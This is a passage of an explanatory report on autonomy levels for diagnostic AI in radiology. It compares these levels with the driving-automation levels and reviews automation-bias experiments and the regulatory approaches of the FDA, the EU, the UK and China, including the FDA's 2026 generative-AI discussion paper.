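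The same program could, in principle, fill either role. As a supporting reader it saves work, but a cancer that both it and the first radiologist miss never reaches a second radiologist. As an additional reader it creates work and can only add recalls, provided the radiologists read as carefully as before. At least one radiologist reads every mammogram in both cases, so a scale based on whether a human checks each image would give both roles the same level. The hospital could not tell from that level whether the AI was meant to save time or to find more cancers.

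*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* argues that giving people and software clear, separate roles may let them compensate for each other's errors, but that a poorly specified division of work can undermine this advantage. For instance, a department that allocates cases according to the AI's own confidence has no protection from errors the AI makes confidently.

### Whether two raters would agree

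Seventeen of the 25 placements in the table have a question mark, which suggests that independent raters would often disagree. None of the four articles behind the journal scales reports testing whether they do. The closest evidence is Lyell and Magrabi's high agreement on their own three classes, which are not among the five scales compared.

Published descriptions of IDx-DR conflict. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* places it at "the most advanced autonomy level (full automation)" and recommends the same criteria as Bitterman, Aerts and Mak. But the top level of their scale means full autonomy in any medical setting, which IDx-DR does not have. The National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment* also cites their scale but calls IDx-DR only "autonomous". The two publications apparently agree that IDx-DR belongs in the scale's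 upper group but disagree about its level.

The billing scheme has been used the most in practice. The AMA based its 2026 revision partly on more than four years of feedback from applications. The feedback helped identify unclear definitions, but it cannot replace an agreement rate, because applicants have a commercial interest in which class their product receives.

A test of agreement between raters could use public FDA summaries, as the review of surgical robots did. Besides assigning levels, the raters should record who reads the image, who signs the report, and who takes over if the software fails. If they agreed on those facts but chose different levels, the scale's definitions would be at fault. If they disagreed on the facts, the manufacturers' descriptions would need fixing before the scale.

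## Where the comparison with driving holds and where it fails

The scales often assign different levels to the same product. Some of this disagreement comes from careless copying of the driving levels, which more careful copying could fix. The rest may come from the comparison itself, if reading a scan differs from driving in ways that change what a person should watch for.

### What the driving levels get right

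SAE International's driving automation standard separates the questions of who performs the task, who monitors it and who takes over when it goes wrong. An older edition, *J3016* (2016), points out that a system capable of driving may not be capable of taking over, and vice versa. Hospitals need the same distinction. A program can be excellent at reporting clearly normal chest X-rays and useless on badly positioned ones, so somebody has to decide in advance who reads those.

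Someone who helped develop the standard told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that there were "no in-betweens". That rule would exclude vague medical levels such as Wang and colleagues' L4.

Driving regulators have also shown how exactly operating conditions can be stated. In a working draft of rules for automated shuttles, the European Commission (2021) listed the lowest visibility in fog, the heaviest rainfall and the strongest wind in which a shuttle could run. The FDA's label for IDx-DR, which sets a minimum age and a single camera model, is nearly as exact, and much more so than Ghuwalewala and colleagues' "predefined conditions".

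The comparison is most useful as a warning about the middle levels. At Level 2, a driver has to keep watching the system even though she rarely has to intervene. A radiologist who approves AI results is in much the same position, and several experiments have tested how well radiologists cope with it.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first 10, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

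| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, got fewer than half of the categories right when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how they would have done alone, so part of each gap may come from the help of right suggestions rather than the harm of wrong ones.

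*Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, that it erred far more often than software in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The high error rate could bias the result in either direction. Real software would mislead radiologists less often, but its longer runs of correct answers might make them trust it more.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used a real product made by Lunit. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with it. The researchers had filled the set with the software's mistakes, including 14 cancers it had missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This is apparently the experiment behind the 32% difference that Hall reported.

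The readers did not always follow the software's marks. On 14 mammograms without cancer that it had wrongly marked, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39% when they used AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these mammograms, where the marks scored only 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without AI, and two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them. Or the readers may have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Everyone read without AI first, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

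In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied false alarms from a commercial program that looks for aneurysms, or bulges in the brain's arteries. Nine radiologists, including three trainees with little experience of brain scans, read 20 scans with and without the program. Without it, the trainees were certain in 19 of 30 ratings that the places it wrongly marked were harmless. With it, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. Three specialists were certain in 19 of 30 ratings either way. But the trainees found all the aneurysms with the program and only 69% without it.

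A radiologist can check a mark from the software by looking again at that spot, but when it marks nothing, she has to search the whole image. That may be why the specialists resisted false alarms while experienced NHS readers overlooked unmarked cancers, though both studies are too small to settle it. Many of Kim and colleagues' readers assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and worried little about aneurysms it might miss.

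AI can still help on balance. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* compared 12 radiologists' readings of mammograms with and without AI. According to RSNA (2025), AI made them more accurate and helped them focus more on suspicious areas. This should help them find cancers that the software marks, but it could make them more likely to overlook cancers that the software misses.

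Radiologists also sometimes disregard software when it is right. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers missed 45 cancers, including 13 that the AI had correctly flagged. Telling radiologists to be more sceptical of software could therefore leave some patients without a correct diagnosis.

Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* tested a related remedy, explanations that people could check against a chest X-ray. When the AI was wrong, participants looked at the image for an average of 5.12 seconds with these explanations and 4.26 seconds without them. This is promising, but looking at the image for longer does not guarantee that people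 will answer better.

The warning about the middle levels therefore applies to radiology. Radiologists are susceptible in experiments, but the experiments included far more AI errors than a clinic would normally see, so they cannot show how many patients are harmed.

### Seconds to take over

A car at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 17 metres a second, so a person who takes over has to understand the traffic almost at once. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping, therefore sets detailed rules for the handover. When the system requests a takeover, the car must suspend whatever the driver was doing on its displays. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must perform a manoeuvre that minimises the risk, such as stopping.

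The handover from software to human that carmakers find so difficult is much easier in radiology, because an X-ray can usually wait. If software cannot handle the former smoker's image, it can leave the image in the queue, and the radiologist will see exactly what she would have seen without the software. ChestLink would have left most of the Danish X-rays to radiologists, none of whom would have had to react within seconds.

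The comparison with driving holds for response times, although the limits would be longer. Some readings are urgent, but even then doctors have minutes rather than seconds. In a trial at four stroke centres, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, automated alerts and group messaging shortened the time to the start of clot removal by about 11 minutes. Festor and colleagues require only that the human's delay be acceptable for the task, so a scale could specify ten minutes for a suspected stroke and several days for a routine X-ray.

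The comparison with driving works less well for monitoring. A Level 2 system takes over steering and braking while the driver keeps watching the road, but reading a scan is mostly watching. To confirm that an X-ray is normal, the radiologist has to search it herself, which is most of the job the software was supposed to do. Close supervision therefore saves her little work beyond measuring and typing. Kim and colleagues' readers took 136 seconds per scan with AI and 179 without it, but as at Northwestern, some of the saving may have come from searching less. Giving the radiologist more time would not solve this problem, because the hospital wants to save that time.

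A person who rarely does the job may also get worse at it. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods and was not randomised, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, a radiologist serving as a backup would need regular practice without the software, however much time she had to respond.

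### Recognising an unfamiliar case

A car can measure many of its operating conditions. Under United Nations rules, a lane-keeping system continuously checks for faults in itself and measures how far its sensors can detect objects. Its top speed depends on its sensors and the surroundings, so if fog shortens the sensors' range, the system can slow down or prompt the driver to take over.

Software that reads scans can check some conditions in the same way. It can reject a child's X-ray if the image file gives the patient's age. But no field in the file records that the patient has a disease the software has never encountered. A program trained before 2020 could have labelled COVID-19 as ordinary pneumonia, with high confidence, because the two can look alike on an X-ray.

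Software may also return a score for an image that looks different from most others. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examines a mammography program's results in women who had had breast surgery or had clips left in the breast after a biopsy. Doctors later diagnosed 18 cancers in women whose screening result had been negative. The program had given 8 of the 18 mammograms a low score and had marked the cancer itself in only 3. Radiologists had missed these cancers too, and some may not have been visible, so the figures don't prove that the surgery or clips made the program less accurate.

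The usual remedy is an out-of-distribution check, which estimates how closely a new image resembles the software's training images. One method converts each image into a list of numbers and measures how far the new image's list is from the closest training lists. If the distance exceeds a set limit, a radiologist reads the case. IDx-DR's check for blurred or badly framed photographs is a simpler safeguard with the same purpose.

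Suppose 10 of 1,000 chest X-rays are unfamiliar, and a check catches 8 of them but also stops 5% of the rest. Radiologists would have to read about 58 more X-rays, which is little extra work. The two that the check misses are a more serious problem, because they are likely to be the ones that look most ordinary and the software would report them without any warning. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends that clinical systems hand control back when their confidence falls or the task moves beyond its boundary, but this works only if the system can detect the change.

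A manufacturer can also narrow the operating conditions, for instance to adults or to one type of scanner. This works for anything staff can check beforehand, but not for rare diseases, because a clinic can't exclude patients with a rare disease before it knows who has one.

Some problems appear only when someone looks at many patients together. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes sepsis-prediction software that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. A doctor who saw one alert at a time had little chance of noticing this. Monitors such as Vara's ATMON could detect some changes that are visible only across many patients.

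Technical checks therefore resolve much of this objection, since they can catch strange images and some changes in the patient population. The objection still holds for an unfamiliar disease in an ordinary-looking image. Cars also fail to recognise some objects, but they can measure more of the conditions that affect their driving.

### Findings nobody asked about

The former smoker's doctor ordered an X-ray because of a cough. The radiologist might also notice a broken rib, an enlarged heart or free air under the diaphragm, which can mean a perforated bowel. She is expected to report all of these, whereas a program that detects lung nodules will flag none of them.

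Human readers are less thorough than this suggests. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists failed to notice it. The result weakens the case for relying on radiologists to catch what software misses, although a program designed to detect nodules would presumably not have reported the gorilla either.

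Developers could also make the software look for more, but this would cause more false alarms, especially if it searches for diseases the patient is unlikely to have. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* warns of this in what radiologists call opportunistic imaging, where AI screens people who are having a scan for some other reason. Suppose a disease affects 1 in 1,000 of them, and the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It would raise about 55 false alarms for every case it found.

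A better reply is to define the task more narrowly and limit the result to that task. A result of "no referable diabetic retinopathy" does not cover the rest of the eye, which somebody else still has to examine. This works for a screening test with one question, provided the patient understands the limit, but not for software that reports a chest X-ray as normal, because "normal" covers everything on the image.

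A system's level also depends on how its task is defined. In driving, a system must perform the whole driving task to reach Level 3 or above, so one that watched only for pedestrians would not qualify. IDx-DR resembles a Level 4 system if its task is to check for diabetic retinopathy, but it does only part of the work if the task is to examine the eye. Medicine has no agreed definition of a complete reading that would determine which task to use.

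### Mistakes that surface years later

A crash is obvious at once, and the UN rules require the car to store data that help investigators work out what the system and the driver were doing. A missed cancer may stay hidden for months or years. In the study of women with previous breast surgery or clips, the 18 cancers were found a median of 239 days after the negative screening result. That is probably sooner than usual, because doctors found half of them through extra MRI scans for women at high risk.

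The software can repeat a mistake many times before anyone discovers it. Suppose a screening centre examines 2,000 women a month and a fault causes one extra missed cancer per 1,000. About 16 women would be affected in the eight months before a typical missed cancer came to light. Large trials face a delay too. The MASAI investigators published their first safety results in 2023 but could not report interval cancers until 2026.

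An audit of old scans can shorten the wait for outcomes. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* describes an NHS study of 115,973 past mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, so the researchers already knew which women had later developed cancer. Using AI as the second reader raised detection from 7.54 to 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, and the AI detected a quarter of the interval cancers.

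This is a good answer for the software's own accuracy, and a company could run the same audit on every update. It is less useful for a new mammography machine, which has no old scans with known outcomes, and it cannot show whether radiologists will search less carefully once they have the software. In both cases, a hospital still has to wait for patients' later diagnoses.

### How much harm an error does

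A higher level need not mean more danger, as Festor and colleagues pointed out with their lawnmower. A rough formula shows why:

expected harm = patients × error rate × share of errors that nobody corrects × average damage from an uncorrected error

The level mainly affects the third term. Suppose one program reports wrist X-rays without a radiologist and misses ten small fractures, each of which causes a few extra weeks of pain. Another only alerts radiologists to bleeding in the brain. It misses ten bleeds, and the radiologists, who have come to rely on it, overlook one of them. If that patient dies, the program with the lower level of autonomy has contributed to greater harm.

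The effect of an error also depends on the next step in care. Further tests will usually expose a false alarm on a mammogram, but a false all-clear normally ends the investigation, even though the AI's level of autonomy is the same in both cases.

The levels do not measure danger in driving either, and SAE International never intended them to. A Level 4 shuttle moving at walking pace may be less dangerous than a Level 2 car on a motorway. People who mistakenly read the levels as a risk score could avoid the error by stating the disease and the next step in care alongside the level, much as the driving standard pairs a level with its operating conditions. That would answer the objection, but most of the information about harm would then come from the added description, and the level would indicate only who might catch an error.

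## Why regulators have not adopted a scale

No medical regulator is known to have made a published autonomy scale binding for diagnostic AI. The AMA's classes are in official use, but only for billing. Regulators consider how much a program does without a clinician, but they treat this as one aspect of the product's purpose or risk and do not rate it separately.

The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China all publish the rules they use to decide a product's risk class, and none of those rules uses a scale of autonomy levels.

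### Four sets of rules

The FDA classifies medical devices by intended use and risk. It plans to keep this approach for generative AI, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In its questions for an advisory committee, the FDA mentioned whether a human is meant to be "in the loop", which is a yes-or-no distinction, whereas an autonomy scale would have five or six levels.

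In the United Kingdom, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also classify software by its intended purpose. The country's separate regulations on medical radiation restrict autonomous radiology the most, because they require a human to sign the report.

China's National Medical Products Administration comes closer to sorting software by its part in a decision. Under its 2021 guidance, a program with a new and little-proven algorithm belongs in class III, the highest risk class, if it supports clinical decisions, for example by identifying a lesion or judging whether one is malignant. If it only processes or measures data, it belongs in class II. A program that circles the former smoker's spot for a radiologist and one that reports his X-ray without one would probably both be in class III. China's industry ministry has a mandatory safety standard for cars that applies to Level 3 and Level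 4 systems, but the medical regulator has not regulated by level.

The European Union classifies diagnostic software by the harm a wrong decision could do, and its AI Act adds a duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risks, the context and the "level of autonomy", but the Act does not define any levels. It describes what the overseer must be able to do, which includes understanding the system's limits, staying alert to automation bias, overriding an output and stopping the system. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is meant for AI in products that other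 EU safety laws already cover, which should include most diagnostic software.

### A standards report on degrees of autonomy

The nearest thing to an official scale is a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment. The commission published IEC TR 60601-4-1 in 2017 to help manufacturers manage the risks of medical equipment with a "degree of autonomy". The report defines autonomy as the capacity to monitor, generate options, select one and carry it out with little or no operator intervention.

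For the former smoker's X-ray, a program would monitor by analysing the image, generate options by listing what the spot might be, select by settling on suspected cancer, and execute by sending the report. These four functions distinguish a program that lists five possible causes of the spot and leaves the choice to the radiologist from one that names a single cause, though many scales would group the two together.

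Regulators could not easily turn the document into a rule for radiology software. It is an IEC technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements. It also belongs to the 60601 series, which covers electrical equipment such as ventilators and surgical robots and mostly excludes diagnostic software running on a hospital's server. Like Article 14, the report makes the degree of autonomy a factor in risk management but does not use it to determine which rules apply.

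### Reasons given and reasons inferred

No regulator appears to have published its reasons for not adopting a scale, though regulators have explained their own methods. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the FDA as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". The agency looks at what a product is for and what could go wrong. Any account of why regulators have not adopted a scale is therefore an inference, and some inferences are stronger than others.

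The best explanation, which follows from regulators' stated method, is that an autonomy level would change neither a device's class nor whether a suitable predicate exists. American law already determines both. A company whose program was rated Level 2 would still have to show that it was substantially equivalent to a product on the market, so the scale would add a label to its file without reducing the work required.

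The scales disagree, for example about IDx-DR's level, so a regulator would have to pick one or write another. This is a weaker explanation for the lack of adoption, because car regulators solved the same problem. The American road safety agency published its own five-level scheme in 2013 and switched to SAE International's levels in 2016, which it could do because an established standards body maintained them. Most of the medical scales come from small groups of researchers, and no comparable body revises them or answers questions about doubtful cases.

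Nobody has shown that independent raters place products consistently on these scales, or that higher levels predict more harm. This lack of validation probably matters less to regulators than researchers might hope. Governments began using SAE International's levels of driving automation without such evidence, and the AMA put its classes into force, then revised them after several years of complaints. Validation would matter more if a company challenged its product's level in court, because the regulator would have to defend a boundary that two careful reviewers might draw differently.

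Most authorised products also fall into the lowest levels. Nearly all American software that checks radiology scans for disease leaves the radiologist to read every image, so a typical scale would put it at one of two levels. The FDA's categories divide these products more finely, by whether they mark a spot, score it or send an alert. A scale would mainly add distinctions among products that are not on sale in American radiology. This explanation could weaken if the FDA begins to authorise software that drafts reports or reports normal scans autonomously.

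### What the radiology societies asked for

Professional opposition is the other common explanation. In June 2020, after an FDA workshop on AI in imaging, the ACR and the RSNA wrote to the agency that they thought it unlikely the FDA could assure the safety and effectiveness of autonomous AI in radiology without more rigorous testing, surveillance and other oversight.

*Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) is a joint statement by the ACR, the RSNA and the Canadian, European, and Australian and New Zealand (RANZCR) societies. It suggests ways to monitor tools in clinical use and to judge whether they are suitable "for possible autonomous function". The societies thus treated autonomy as possible for a product if the evidence supported it, although RANZCR's own position paper that year opposed removing the radiologist.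 The joint statement also cites Ghuwalewala and colleagues' levels, so the societies knew of at least one scale.

In 2026 the ACR and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) followed with a practice parameter on AI. The ACR writes practice parameters for radiologists to use in their own departments, whereas it wrote the 2020 letter to a regulator deciding what to allow on the market. The change of audience suggests that AI has become ordinary equipment in radiology, though using it this way is still far from accepting reports that no radiologist has read.

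This history may help explain why American radiology has no autonomous products, but it does little to explain why regulators have not adopted a scale. The societies objected to software working alone, and a scale would not by itself permit that. An opponent of autonomy could even use a scale to specify how much autonomy software should have, as Walach did when he argued that radiology should go no further than Level 3.

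### The FDA's two axes

Of these regulators, the FDA has come closest to a scale of its own, in a discussion paper it released on 18 August 2026. The paper covers only generative AI, so ContaCT and IDx-DR would be outside it, but a tool that drafts radiology reports would be a typical case.

On its web page, the FDA describes *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* as "for discussion purposes only" and says the document does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what it discusses. The document is not guidance or policy. The FDA asked for comments by 19 October.

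The FDA had a practical reason to look for a new approach. It normally tests software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but for generative AI the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The agency also has little experience with such devices. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics counts one partial exception, an UpDoc product the FDA cleared in December 2025, which uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed protocol underneath.

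The paper grades each function of a device on two axes, and risk rises along both. The activity axis measures how far the function directs or takes action, and how independently. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), lists four positions on this axis, from non-directive information to fully autonomous action. The consequences axis runs from limited to severe and measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

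Unlike the driving levels, the harm axis separates tasks that are equally supervised but differ in risk. For instance, software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection poses less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if clinicians supervise both equally closely. Advice can also carry high risk despite its low position on the activity axis. Innolitics reports that the paper places recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid and advising on insulin adjustments high, though both only give information.

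### The former smoker's X-ray on the grid

The table applies the activity axis to generative software that analyses the former smoker's X-ray. Its placements are inferred from the FDA's examples, which include a heart-risk score, an urgent recommendation to seek emergency care, and a diagnosis.

| Position on the activity axis | What the software does with his X-ray |
|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Estimates his risk of developing lung cancer |
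| Informational, action-directing | Strongly recommends a CT scan of the spot |
| Action-taking, supervised by a clinician | Records suspected cancer and orders the CT under a radiologist's supervision |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Does the same with no clinician involved |

A wrong answer has serious consequences in every row, because a missed cancer could delay treatment by months. If the software instead checked whether a simple wrist fracture had healed, all four rows would move towards the limited end. But the grid cannot rank every pair of products. An autonomous wrist program is further along the activity axis than a supervised cancer program, but its mistakes do less harm. To rank the two, somebody would have to decide how large a difference in harm outweighs a step of independence.

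Suppose a drafting tool writes "14 mm nodule in the right upper lobe; CT recommended" for the radiologist to sign. The tool seems to provide action-directing information, since nothing happens until she approves the draft. But a draft may also state a diagnosis, and the FDA counts assigning a diagnosis as taking action, which would move the tool up to the supervised position. The tool's classification depends on whether a diagnosis in an unsigned draft has been "assigned" to anybody.

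A draft report that misses a spot on the lung is harder to classify. The sentence "The lungs are clear" recommends no action, so its wording is non-directive, yet it could do more harm than a needless CT scan. Innolitics reports that the FDA intends to judge how directive an output is by its substance, and that it recognises software can err by escalating too little as well as too much. A normal report that ends an investigation should therefore count as directing what happens next, although none of the FDA's published examples settles the question.

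The consequences axis also combines how much harm an error does with whether anyone can catch it. The FDA is considering a higher position for measurements that users cannot verify, and perhaps for outputs that patients see, because a patient may not recognise a mistake. A radiologist can remeasure a nodule in a few seconds, for example, but cannot check an estimate of blood flow through a coronary artery by looking at the CT scan, so the estimate would sit higher on the axis. Two products could therefore share a position even if one was placed there because its errors are harmful and the other because its errors are hard to catch.

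Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the supervised position as continuous supervision by a clinician. A generative tool that released normal reports on its own and sent the others to a radiologist would be autonomous for some patients and supervised for the rest. The axis also has no position for a clinician who acts as a backup or audits a sample afterwards.

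### From a position to evidence

The FDA is considering using a product's position to decide how much evidence a manufacturer must supply. It would evaluate the software somewhat as medical schools and hospitals evaluate doctors, first testing knowledge and safe behaviour, then confirming them in realistic conditions. Innolitics lists ten elements for the tests, including whether the software shows false confidence, communicates in a way that encourages automation bias, and pauses for a human before doing something irreversible.

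For the confirmation stage, the manufacturer could test the software on past cases, run it in shadow mode with its output hidden, use actors as patients, have clinicians judge its work on real cases, or run a prospective study. Riskier products would need stronger evidence. For a drafting tool, the choice of method matters as much as its rigour. Shadow mode would measure only the accuracy of the drafts, whereas a study in which radiologists edit and sign them could show whether radiologists notice when a draft leaves out a nodule.

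The most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells services to companies that would benefit, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of the software at one moment, while monitoring can detect failures nobody predicted. This argument is sound for software that changes often. But the FDA gave a good reason for caution when it turned down Harrison.ai's petition in April, which was that radiologists often cannot tell at the time whether an output is wrong. Monitoring would therefore need a reliable way to find errors. One option in the paper is to have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, which could work if the sample is large enough to catch rare mistakes.

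### The comments

The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The comments came from patients, healthcare providers and companies, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers and AI developers, filed one of the more detailed responses, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports the two axes, independence and harm, for thinking about risk but opposes letting them become "a de facto new classification system". It argues that they should influence how much evidence the FDA expects, while existing law continues to determine a device's class and route to market. The Chamber's members have an interest in keeping familiar routes open, but the legal point is serious and would apply at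 least as strongly to a scale from a medical journal.

The Chamber also objects that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on the axes. The boundary between informing someone and directing them is unclear, so two companies could describe similar products differently. The drafting tool shows that this worry is reasonable. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples from different areas of medicine, which the published autonomy scales also lack.

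It also warns that if a small difference in how a company describes its product led to a much larger burden, companies would design around that sharp boundary instead of reducing the risk. A drafting tool might write "CT could be considered" instead of "CT recommended" to look less directive, though the radiologist would probably respond the same way. Crowell & Moring reports that the FDA is already considering whether "talk to your doctor" makes an output less directive, and Innolitics and the Chamber both read the paper to mean that it does not.

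Healthcare providers focused on responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. Many autonomy scales instead assume that clinicians are responsible for the output they approve from supervised software. A radiologist who signs 100 AI drafts a day has reason to object to that assumption, because she can check each draft against its image but cannot measure how often the software is wrong across thousands of patients.

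### How soon this could become policy

The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that many companies had expected draft guidance. The FDA took a similar path with AI devices in general, publishing a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, with the main guidance coming years later. Covington also finds it unclear how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes, or what evidence each part of the grid would require. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said that the goal is "formal policy guidance".

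The FDA may need Congress to change the law before it can adopt a scale. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* concludes that the approach in the agency's paper would "almost certainly" require changes to the law. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, has released a draft bill that would settle which AI health products the FDA oversees and let it review software changes on a rolling basis. The committee took comments on the draft until 1 December. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a division between higher-risk and lower-risk tools but doesn't mention levels of autonomy.
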